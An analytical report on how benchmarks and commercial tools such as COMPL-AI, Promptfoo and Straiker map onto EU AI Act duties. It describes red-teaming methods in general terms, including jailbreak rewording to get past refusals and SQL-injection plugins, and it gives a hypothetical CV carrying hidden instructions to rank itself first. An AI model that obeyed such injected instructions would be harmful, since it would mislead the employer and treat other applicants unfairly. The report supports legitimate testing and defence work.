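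Privacy and data governance makes up a fifth of the overall score and rests on two tests in which no model scored below 0.98. COMPL-AI calls these two tests "largely ineffective", so this part of the score mostly raises every model's average.

Missing results also affect the comparison. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for robustness and predictability, against 0.81 for Claude 3 Opus, but the authors could run only two of the five tests on Claude. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 0.83 on those two, so most of its lead came from the three tests not run on Claude.

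The low fairness scores come largely from one test. The model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to a user with a neutral description and then to a user with a stated religion, age, occupation or other attribute. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 films score 10/30, or 0.33. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.13 on this test and 0.88 on the other fairness test, for an average of about 0.50. A small overlap may reflect stereotypes, but it could also come from suggesting gentler films to a younger viewer.

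In the other fairness test, the model guesses from personal details whether someone earns more than a certain amount. The score depends on how differently the model treats men and women, not on whether its guesses are correct, so a model that put everyone in the same income group would get a perfect 1.00. Two of the twelve models scored 1.00.

The paper concludes that none of the twelve models complied fully with the Act. The authors based this finding less on the scores than on their observation that providers disclosed too little about their training data and methods to meet even the non-technical requirements. They also acknowledged that they could not draw firm conclusions about compliance from the scores without official standards. None of the duties they had mapped applied yet in October 2024.

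### No test for human oversight

Recital 27 calls for AI systems that people can appropriately control and oversee, and Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed this way. Guldimann and colleagues decided that this principle concerns society and the whole system, and places no technical requirement on the underlying model. COMPL-AI therefore has no test for it, and the overall score is the average of the scores for the other five principles.

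This is a defensible reading, since most of what Article 14 covers lies outside the model, and leaving the cell empty is more honest than filling it with a loosely related benchmark. But COMPL-AI may have ruled out a benchmark a little early, because some aspects of oversight depend on the model. For example, a benchmark could measure whether a model stops partway through a long task when a user tells it to.

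### Interpretability as calibration error

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must also describe any technical measures that help deployers do so. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system should be able to interpret its output correctly.

The authors judged that methods for examining the inner workings of language models did not scale well enough for realistic uses. They tested calibration instead, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share it gets right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

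ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* is the number in group *b*, *acc_b* is the share of that group that is correct, and *conf_b* is the group's average confidence. Take an invented model that answers 100 quiz questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
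| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The error is 0.09. Because higher scores are better in COMPL-AI, the model would presumably receive 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

COMPL-AI has two such tests. In one, the model answers trivia questions based on Wikipedia and then, in a second prompt, assesses whether its answer is correct. In the other, the model picks a film title to match a row of emojis, and COMPL-AI calculates the error from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 on the two tests combined, and Qwen1.5-72B had the lowest score, 0.61.

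Good calibration has some value for a deployer. If hiring software displayed a reliable confidence level next to each assessment, the recruiter would know which ones to check. But a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on nurses' CVs, and a confidence level doesn't explain why an applicant was ranked fortieth.

Even a perfect score can be useless. The invented model got 67 answers right. If it had stated 67 per cent confidence for every question, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Guldimann and colleagues concede that calibration leaves out other aspects of interpretability, but they kept the legal term as the label, so a reader who sees only "Interpretability: 0.98" gets a much better impression than the test supports.

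### A copyright policy and a memorisation test

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect any reservation of rights, such as a newspaper's opt-out from having its articles mined for data.

The COMPL-AI memorisation test uses 1,000 extracts from copyrighted books in the Pile, a public collection of text that developers of several open models used for training. The model receives the beginning of an extract and continues it. The extract counts as memorised if the continuation shares enough word sequences with the original (a BLEU score above 0.75) or differs from it by fewer than five single-character edits. Eleven of the twelve models scored 0.99 or 1.00, and the other scored 0.98.

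A high score shows that the model rarely reproduced these passages under this kind of prompt, but it provides almost no evidence about the provider's policy. A provider could ignore every opt-out, train on the material, and still score 0.99 as long as the model doesn't recite it. Another provider might license all its books and score worse because its model has memorised more of their text. Checking compliance with the duty itself would require reading the policy and examining how the company collects data.

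Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only certain books and that memorisation is hard to measure. For most of the models, they also didn't know what was in the training data. Their privacy test, which asks for people's email addresses, has the same weakness, and all twelve models scored 1.00 on it.

### Seventy-four questions about being human

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty already applies, unlike those in Articles 13 and 14.

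One COMPL-AI benchmark asks models 74 yes-or-no questions written by ChatGPT, some straightforward and some misleading, such as "Can you verify your human status?" The score is the share of answers in which the model says it is not human. Three models scored 1.00. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59, or about 44 of the 74 questions, and Yi-34B scored 0.36, or about 27.

Of the four translations, this one matches its clause most closely. A chatbot that claims to be human when someone asks is plainly a problem under Article 50, and a score of 0.36 gives a developer good reason to investigate. But the duty is to inform people, including those who never ask. A notice at the top of the chat window could inform them regardless of how the model answers, and a website could present a model with a perfect score as "Anna from customer service". If the company also instructs the model to stay in character as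 Anna, the score measured without that instruction may no longer apply.

### Requirements without a test of their own

COMPL-AI gives no score for explainability because its authors found no usable benchmark. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to describe, where applicable, features of the system that help to explain its output. A language model will readily produce an explanation of its answer, but the authors cite research showing that such explanations are often unreliable. They call for more research.

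COMPL-AI also gives corrigibility no score, and the legal basis for including it was thin. Article 7 lists what the Commission should consider when it adds new uses to the high-risk list, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. In hiring, for example, the Commission would ask whether a rejected applicant can get the decision changed. COMPL-AI argues that providers have an interest in corrigible systems because poor corrigibility might lead to a high-risk classification. That may be true, but it does not make corrigibility a requirement for a model.

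Neither gap lowers a model's score, because an average includes only the tests that someone ran. Traceability did lower the scores, because COMPL-AI had a test for it and no model had a watermark.

COMPL-AI reuses results from its other tests for Article 9, on risk management, and Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they use it. It combines the two articles into a "summary of risks", which collects the scores for capabilities, robustness, bias, fairness and resistance to attacks.

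COMPL-AI recognised that much of a rights assessment depends on the particular use. Its summary can be a helpful starting point, but it contains no new evidence, since a low score for biased answers would appear first under bias and then again as information about risk. A public employment office that assessed the hiring software under Article 27 would still have to find out which applicants it affects and what they can do about a mistake.

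Some parts of COMPL-AI fit the law better. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to record evaluation results in their technical documentation, so benchmark scores are part of what they must supply. COMPL-AI also provides forms for energy use and the general description of a model, which the law requires providers to document.

### Testing the model apart from the system

Guldimann and colleagues assumed access to the model and nothing else. This assumption made the study possible, because outsiders can test a model without its provider's cooperation and compare many models under similar conditions. It also suits the duties concerning general-purpose models themselves, including the duty to evaluate the most capable ones.

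Translating the Act into benchmarks works much less well for Article 15. The article requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. COMPL-AI tests this with two collections of prompts. One comes from an online game in which players tried to trick a model into revealing a password or granting access without it. The other has 14 scenarios in which the user tries to make the model break a rule it must follow. Neither covers theft of the model, tampering with its training data, or the security of the servers.

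Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the software to rank that CV first. Whether this works depends partly on the model and partly on whether the software removes hidden text before the model reads it, so a simple filter could protect a weak model. Even a strong model could do damage if the trick works once in a thousand times and the company lets the model send rejection letters without review. The hiring company therefore needs to test the complete software with CVs like this one. The COMPL-AI score is mainly useful for choosing a model to start from.

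### From an unofficial framework to an "AI Act checker"

A footnote on the paper's first page warns that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance". It adds that nobody should treat the assessments as legally binding, and that the authors do not belong to any EU institution.

The launch publicity made bolder claims than the paper. On 16 October 2024 LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced the first "compliance evaluation framework" for the Act and reported that several models fell short of regulatory requirements. Its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, was more cautious, saying that companies could now evaluate their systems against the "technical interpretation" of the Act. The company also suggested that the difficulty of testing for copyright and privacy was a reason to refine the regulation, whereas the paper had attributed that difficulty mostly to the benchmarks.

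The same announcement quoted Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, who welcomed the study and the platform as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". His statement did not approve any test or score. Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported that the Commission had followed the tool's development but could not verify external tools.

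Much of the press coverage dropped such qualifications or put them far down. Reuters opened by reporting that prominent models were "falling short of European regulations". Its article said that EU officials had "welcomed" the tool, but the version in VOA's *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* said they had "supported" it. SiliconANGLE's *LatticeFlow releases framework for checking LLMs’ compliance with the EU AI Act* (2024) said the software could determine how thoroughly a model "implements AI Act rules". Tech Monitor, citing the company, wrote that developers could test whether their models comply.

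Reuters also reported scores without their context. The 0.46 it gave for GPT-3.5 Turbo on "discriminatory output" is the average of 0.83 for guessing incomes and 0.08 for the film lists. The article gave Claude 3 Opus an overall score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 in the paper. Recalculating from the paper's figures without traceability gives about 0.89 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The public leaderboard had probably left out traceability, the one requirement that every model failed completely.

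*Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the published totals differed from those in the paper, and that COMPL-AI was unofficial and set no thresholds for compliance. Yet it ended by welcoming "a largely automated path to demonstrating compliance", which COMPL-AI can't provide without such thresholds.

The language became even stronger in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model. LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported on two "distilled" models, smaller models that DeepSeek had built on models from Meta and Alibaba. They ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias, but did well at avoiding toxic text. INSAIT described the same results as "regulatory flaws".

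ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* then said that R1 itself might be incompatible with the Act, citing a score of 0.15 for resistance to prompt attacks and quoting Article 15(5). The score belonged to a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, not to R1. It was still alarming for anyone who planned to use the smaller model, since Llama 2-70B had scored 0.43 on the same test. However, Article 15 covers only high-risk systems and did not yet apply. ITPro did add that COMPL-AI could not provide an official analysis.

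### The authors' case for a concrete first draft

The researchers argued that somebody had to start translating the Act into benchmarks. Co-author Robin Staab says in *How law-abiding is AI?*, Sciena's account of the work at ETH, that developers can't tell whether their models comply without a standard interpretation of terms such as "safety" and "explainability". The team gave its results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, hoping to help the experts who were then drafting a code of practice for those models.

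The mapping is worth publishing because it gives critics something specific to assess. A committee can debate the meaning of "interpretability" for months, but once someone proposes measuring it by calibration on trivia questions, its members can say exactly what is wrong with the proposal. Regulators can also see from the empty cells which duties nobody yet knows how to test. Since the code and data are public, critics can propose a better benchmark and run it on the same models.

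The argument gives much less support to using the scores as evidence of compliance. Tsankov told Reuters that, "with a greater focus on optimising for compliance", providers could prepare well for the rules. A provider that optimised for COMPL-AI would train its model to answer 74 questions correctly and to recommend the same films to everybody. The correct answers would help users a little, but the identical recommendations would raise the fairness score without making hiring software any fairer.

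### The rebuilt suite

The maintainers have since replaced much of the original suite. *COMPL-AI*, the project's software page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a second version built on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The maintainers wanted benchmarks that remain hard for the best models, and they have changed how some of the old ones work. For example, the first version scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to each option, but models now write out full answers. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name.

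The new list contains no test for copyright, privacy, training data or watermarks. Almost every model had passed the copyright and privacy tests, so removing them is an improvement in one way, but the principle of privacy and data governance now has no test. Nine of the 27 benchmarks measure capabilities, up from five, although the paper had criticised developers for concentrating on them. The list still uses calibration as a proxy for interpretability.

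The maintainers describe the update as unfinished and plan to add tests for the safety and security chapter of the code of practice. The mapping will also need another legal check because it quotes the 2024 text of the Act, which legislators amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions, so a user can see whether a clause behind a test has changed.

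### AIR-Bench 2024 and tests of what a model refuses

AIR-Bench 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, instead starts from the risks named in eight government regulations, from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies. It sorts these risks into 314 narrow categories and tests them with 5,694 prompts, most of which ask the model for something harmful. The score depends on whether the model refuses.

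This ties each test to its label much more directly than in COMPL-AI. If a category concerns instructions for fraud, the prompts are requests for help with fraud. The approach works for risks that can be expressed as a request, but is of little use for testing duties such as logging, documentation or human oversight. It also combines legal rules from different countries with companies' own terms of use. A refusal rate of 95 per cent therefore shows how often a model refuses requests that some government or company considers risky, and a European provider would still have to work out which of the 314 categories EU law covers.

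Aithos LARA, a newer framework from the Aithos Research Foundation, tests conduct more directly. According to Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act*, the framework puts AI agents in simulated workplaces and consumer services where finishing the task may conflict with the AI Act or EU data protection law. An agent in the hiring company's position could, for instance, have to choose between completing a shortlist and handling applicants' data lawfully. These simulations are closer than a film quiz to the situations the law covers, but they leave out the company's own software, staff and records.

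## Commercial tools that offer tests and scores by article

Several software companies offer tests and scores labelled with articles of the AI Act. Their customers are mostly businesses that want to launch a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and worry about fines. Promptfoo, a widely used open-source tool for testing such applications, is a useful example because its documentation shows which tests it runs under each article label.

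### What a red-teaming plugin does

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins for this and describes each as a trained model that produces malicious inputs aimed at a particular weakness. The SQL injection plugin, for instance, writes messages meant to make a chatbot run commands on the database behind it.

The developer describes what the application is for and chooses plugins. Each plugin writes a batch of messages, and Promptfoo sends them to the application. The developer can also choose a "strategy", such as a jailbreak, which rewords the messages to get past the application's refusals. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each reply is acceptable, and Promptfoo reports which attacks succeeded.

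Suppose the hiring company from the earlier sections has built an assistant that answers recruiters' questions about applicants. A plugin that tests for leaks of personal data might prompt it for the home address of someone who applied to a different employer. If the assistant gives the address, the company has found a serious fault before any customer does.

### General tests under legal names

Promptfoo also has presets, which are test suites with a clause mapping built in. Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* documents the preset "eu:ai-act". It groups 15 of the 157 plugins under 14 legal headings: six practices that the page presents as banned by Article 5, and the eight areas of Annex III. A developer can run the whole preset with one line of configuration, or pick a single heading. Three of the headings show how the mapping works:

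| Legal item | What the plugins test | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time remote biometric identification (Article 5) | Leaks of personal data, directly or from session data; other privacy violations | Law enforcement may not use it in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions |
| Social scoring (Article 5) | Spreading false information; relying on a user's incorrect assumption | Nobody may score people on their behaviour or characteristics if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
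| Migration control (Annex III) | Direct leaks of personal data; hate speech; privacy violations | Certain uses by public authorities, such as helping to decide asylum claims, are legal but high-risk |

The plugins test what a chatbot replies, but Article 5 and Annex III describe what people use AI systems for. Because of this category error, a system can pass the tests even though its use is prohibited or high-risk, or fail them even though its use is neither.

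A police force might compare live camera footage from a railway station with a list of wanted people. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, which reproduces the law's original wording, gives the exceptions that might allow this. One covers locating a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Whether the operation is legal therefore depends on whom the police are looking for and why. The system may not have a chat window. If it has one and never reveals personal data, it can pass all the tests under this heading while the police use it illegally. An airline's chatbot could fail the same tests by giving out a passenger's phone number, even though it has never processed an image of a face.

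The airline should fix the leak, which may well breach data protection law, but the leak has nothing to do with biometric identification. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) adds that this ban covers only the use of such systems by law enforcement, not their sale. A developer testing its own product therefore cannot find out whether a future customer will break the rule. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

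Annex III lists high-risk uses and does not prohibit them, so it is unclear what failing a test under one of its headings would mean. A system that helps officials decide asylum claims remains high-risk even if it never writes a hateful sentence, and a perfect result on the preset would not remove any of its provider's duties.

Some of the tests also reverse the roles in the law. Article 5 bans certain systems that manipulate people. Under "subliminal manipulation", the preset runs a plugin called "hijacking", which checks whether a user can divert the application from its purpose, for example by getting the airline's chatbot to write an essay. Here the user is manipulating the chatbot, so a shopping assistant designed to deceive its customers could pass by staying on task.

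The "Overreliance" plugin has the same problem. According to the plugin catalogue, it tests whether the model relies too much on a user's incorrect assumption. But the page recommends it for hiring systems to "ensure human oversight in decisions", which suggests that it tests whether recruiters trust the software too much.

The preset reuses a few tests many times. The plugin that tests for direct leaks of personal data appears under nine of the 14 headings. Real-time biometric identification, biometric categorisation and the Annex III heading for biometrics all use the same three plugins, so one set of results would count as evidence about two banned practices and about a group of systems that the law permits. Promptfoo advises developers who use the Annex III heading to describe the relevant biometric behaviour in their settings. This may make the attacks more relevant, but the grader will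 still assess only replies.

For hiring, the preset checks for imitation of people or brands, leaks of personal data, and overreliance. It includes no test for discrimination, even though Promptfoo has separate plugins for bias on age, disability, gender and race. It also omits the plugin for indirect prompt injection, the closest match to an applicant hiding instructions in a CV. The hiring company could build a better suite from the same catalogue by choosing plugins based on what might go wrong with its software instead of using the legal heading.

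The mapping makes most sense for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. For this category, the preset checks whether an attacker can use the application to run system commands, reach the database or send unauthorised network requests, and whether the model takes more initiative than it should. These are sensible security tests for an agent that can operate equipment at a waterworks, and their results would be relevant to Article 15, but the preset lists them under Annex III.

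### Ten bans in the law and six in the preset

Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) lists the eight practices that Article 5 originally banned. The July 2026 amendment added sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material, which makes ten, or nine if the two additions count as one. The preset includes only five of the ten. Apart from the two additions, it lacks:

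- predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education.

The preset's sixth item, "post remote biometric identification" (identifying people in recorded footage), is not on the law's list. The Act treats such systems as high-risk, and under Article 26, police who use one to find a suspect must generally request authorisation within 48 hours at the latest. During the 2023 negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to ban the practice, with exceptions, so the item may come from an earlier draft of the law.

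Because of this mistake, a company that makes software for searching recorded footage might conclude from the preset that its product is illegal, when it needs to prepare for a conformity assessment. The omissions are more dangerous, because a company could run every Article 5 test in the preset without being prompted to check whether its call-centre software infers employees' emotions from their voices. *Chapter II*, from an independent guide to the Act, recommends checking for banned practices before any other compliance work, since no assessment or documentation can make them lawful.

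*Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance*, a company blog post by Vanessa Sauter from before the bans took effect in February 2025, had already listed two of the missing bans, crime prediction and emotion inference. It also showed how developers could write their own rules for Promptfoo to test. One example rule tells an application not to give users a social score or infer whether a person is likely to commit a crime. A test based on this rule would be much closer to Article 5 than a test for misinformation, because it would at least detect a score, though an investigator would still have to find out what someone did with that score.

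The two new bans, which already apply, suit red teaming better than the older ones. Under the amendment, a provider breaks them by selling a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A system's outputs are direct evidence on that second condition. If testers can repeatedly get past an image generator's safeguards with ordinary requests, its provider has a legal problem. The European Parliament and Council say in the amendment's introductory paragraphs that adequate safeguards should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. They also describe red teaming to check compliance as legitimate under the ban on child abuse material. This depends on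 a defence in national law, however, so a provider needs legal advice before it starts testing.

Promptfoo has plugins for sexual content and child exploitation, but the preset doesn't include them. A provider of image or video software would also have to check that the tests examine the images themselves and not only text.

### The claim of complete testing

On its page, Promptfoo recommends running the whole preset "for complete EU AI Act compliance testing". Directly below, it says that compliance also requires measures for documentation, transparency, human oversight and quality management. These include a risk management system, instructions for use, a way to stop the system and procedures for reporting incidents. "Complete" therefore refers at most to the part of compliance that red teaming can cover.

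Other people in the company may never read the page. If an engineer runs the preset and forwards the results, a manager sees "EU AI Act" above a row of passed tests and has no reason to suspect that the technical documentation is missing.

The timeline on the page is out of date as well, because it does not include the postponement of the high-risk requirements.

Promptfoo offers similar presets for EU data protection law and for ISO/IEC 42001, and suggests combining them with the AI Act preset. The same caution applies to the ISO preset, because attacks on a chatbot can test only a small part of a management standard.

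### OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to offer reports that help these businesses document tests and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". Promptfoo updated its project page on 16 March to say it had joined OpenAI.

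Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and continue to support models from many providers. They reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 used it each month. It may have become more important to OpenAI's own customers since then, because OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*).

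OpenAI, which develops AI models, now owns Promptfoo, a tool that many businesses use to find faults in AI models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. If the hiring company used Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, OpenAI would have an interest in the result. It could improve its models' results without falsifying anything, for example by training them on the kinds of attack that Promptfoo uses, or by putting less effort into plugins that they tend to fail. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either.

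In a commentary on the deal, TinyFish argued that Promptfoo's neutrality had been its main attraction, and complained that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial product. It also reported that the default grader runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. If so, unless the developer changes the setting, an OpenAI model determines whether other companies' models pass.

Open source code provides some protection because anyone can read it, or copy it and start a separate project. But in the free edition, five of the 15 plugins in the AI Act preset, including those for hate speech and misinformation, rely on models that run remotely. Promptfoo generates the attacks for these plugins on its own servers, so it could change the attacks without changing the published code.

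OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes evaluations of its models by four outside organisations, with protocols that cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Similar rules for Promptfoo would reassure users. Until such rules exist, a company that compares models could repeat the important tests with a grader from another developer and read a sample of the replies itself.

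The results can still be used under the AI Act, because under internal control the provider does the assessment itself, and the Act doesn't require an independent test tool. But an authority reading the technical documentation should know that the model's supplier also owns the tool that tested it.

### Straiker's readiness score

Straiker sells security software for AI agents. In its two-page product sheet, *AI Agent Security for the EU AI Act*, the company promises to test a customer's agents by attacking them and to return "a readiness score, pass/fail by chapter, and the fixes".

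It's not clear what passing a chapter would mean. The chapters may be the Act's own, but Chapter III alone runs from Article 6 to Article 49 and covers data governance, human oversight and quality management, as well as the designation of notified bodies, which is a job for national authorities. Straiker claims in the sheet that the product "red-teams every obligation", but attacking a chatbot can't show whether a company has written its technical documentation. The sheet gives neither the scoring method nor the pass mark.

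A table in the sheet matches six articles of the Act with Straiker products:

- For Article 15, it offers repeated attacks, including prompt injection and inputs designed to mislead the model. This is a good match, since the article itself names some of these attacks.
- For Article 10, on data governance, it offers monitoring for leaks and misuse of data. A note excludes the examination of datasets for bias, which is one of the article's main requirements. The note is helpful, but a customer who sees only "pass" next to the article would miss it.
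- For Article 13, on information for deployers, it offers a log of every action the agent takes. Such a log fits Article 12 better, as the sheet partly acknowledges.

Some of these products help a company carry out a duty but don't test anything. For example, a control that lets a supervisor halt an agent can be part of human oversight under Article 14, but installing it doesn't prove that the supervisor will notice a problem in time.

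Straiker's disclaimers are fairly clear. It describes itself as "not your compliance certifier", and states in small print at the end of the sheet that the content is for information only and is not legal advice. It also explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on the customer's use case and role. Yet in the same sheet, Straiker promises to turn readiness into "something you can prove". Readiness has no legal status under the Act, so a customer can't use the score in place of a conformity assessment or to gain a presumption of conformity. Straiker also tells customers that the high-risk duties apply in 2026, which has been wrong since the July amendment.

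### A study of twelve compliance checkers

Many other products question the user instead of running attacks. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of such tools. It found 45 checkers in September 2025 and selected 12, partly by popularity. Eight were questionnaires, including one from the European Commission, two were chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analysed technical material. Promptfoo and Straiker were not in the sample.

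The researchers examined which of 18 articles each checker dealt with:

| Article | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 5 (banned practices) and 6 (high-risk classification) | 10 each |
| 50 (transparency) and 51 (classification of general-purpose models) | 9 each |
| 53 and 55 (duties for general-purpose models) | 7 and 6 |
| 4 (AI literacy) and 16 (provider duties) | 6 each |
| 26 (deployer duties) | 5 |
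| 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 | 5 each |
| 12 (logging) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | 4 each |
| 27 (fundamental rights assessment) and 49 (registration) | 3 each |

The checkers mostly tell users which category their system belongs to, and only a few cover what the provider of a high-risk system must do. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered Articles 9 to 15. Tao and colleagues suggest that classification can be turned into a few questions, whereas the later articles require evidence about data, logs and procedures. Both chatbots covered all of Articles 9 to 15, but partly because a chatbot can discuss almost any article when asked.

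The researchers ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and compared the resulting 48 reports. The cases were emotion recognition at work, software for screening CVs, a shop's chatbot, a supplier of a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. All eight checkers gave a risk level and some duties, but only four identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer, even though the duties depend on it.

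The researchers then measured hedging in the reports by calculating the share of sentences that contained at least one of 213 words and phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "may". The average share was 65.0%, compared with roughly 13% to 23% in collections of text used in earlier research on hedging. The researchers note that those collections consist partly of scientific writing and are not a fair baseline for legal advice.

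A high rate isn't always bad, since the correct answer may depend on a missing fact. The Commission's own checker had the second-highest rate, 0.828. Statworx's checker had the highest, 0.917, but its reports averaged only 3.3 sentences, so one cautious sentence could change the rate by about 0.3.

TÜV's checker had the lowest rate, 0.339, but confident wording can be worse than hedging when the answer is wrong, and this checker made one of the clearest legal errors in the study. It classified any system with real-time biometric identification as banned, regardless of whether law enforcement would use it in a public place. A user whose system was lawful had to answer inaccurately to continue.

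The reports also contained little practical guidance. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 contained no next step for the user, and most of those stated a duty instead. If statements of duty count as useful guidance, only about 33 of the 220 sentences lack it, so this result depends heavily on what one expects from a checker.

Two of the twelve checkers gave compliance scores whose basis was not always clear. Tao and colleagues warn that such a score may come from a user's own answers, or from comparing documents with a checklist, without any test of the AI system. A careless developer who ticks "yes" to every question could then score higher than a careful one who admits gaps. COMPL-AI's scores, by contrast, came from benchmark results.

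The chatbots were also unstable. One chatbot classified a system as banned when using GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a user could also keep objecting until the chatbot gave a convenient one. None of the twelve checkers appeared to verify that a user's answers were complete or consistent.

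The paper concludes that the tools are useful only for early orientation, and that relying on them "may foster a false sense of compliance". The researchers did not test this effect on users, so it is a plausible inference. A small company that receives a tidy report with a risk level and a list of duties could easily do nothing more.

The study also collected only one report for each checker and case, so it can't show how much reports vary for the same case. Two people coded the tools and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not publish how often they had agreed. They did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, and they examined only free services. Coverage measures whether a tool deals with an article, not whether its advice is right. The paper gives August 2026 as the date for most remaining duties, although the July amendment had already changed that date for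 high-risk systems.

### Reasons to use these tools

Cost is a strong argument for these tools. A small company may not be able to afford a lawyer and a security team for every prototype. The free edition of Promptfoo allows up to 10,000 test messages a month, according to Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026). Enkrypt AI, a commercial rival, has paid plans from $149 a month. A founder can use a free questionnaire to learn in a few minutes that software for screening CVs is probably high-risk. Even if the founder then has to pay for legal advice, the lawyer can start with better questions.

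They also find faults early. Developers can run Promptfoo automatically whenever they change an application, so if a new prompt causes the hiring assistant to reveal applicants' addresses, the company may find out the same day. An outside assessor who visits once a year might not discover this for months.

Repeated tests also leave records, which are useful for the testing that Articles 9 and 17 require. The hiring company should save the attack messages as well as the results, because a plugin may generate different messages next time. It should also record the versions of the application and the grader, and set its pass mark before the run. With these records, an authority could see that the assistant revealed personal data in 14 of 500 attacks in March and in none of the same 500 after a fix in April. The company should label that result "attempts to obtain applicants' personal data",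 because the authority would learn much less about the test from "Annex III, employment".

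## How much of the EU's general-purpose AI code common benchmarks cover

Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, those for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can now fine providers that break them. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

In August 2025, researchers counted how many questions in six well-known benchmarks relate to the risks these providers have to assess. They found almost none on weapons or cyberattacks and none on evading human oversight. These findings are probably right for those six benchmarks, but some of the study's percentages mean much less than they seem to.

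### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55, reproduced in EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
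- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The first duty suits automated tests fairly well, although the article names no benchmark. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details, and its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

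For each risk, the company describes how harm could come about, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model if necessary, and then assess the risk again.

The company also sets the criteria for this decision and, as with the harmonised standards, there is no official pass mark. The company normally defines measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and adds a safety margin in case its tests underestimated what the model can do.

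Benchmarks are one of several evaluation methods in the Code. Others include red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The company must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

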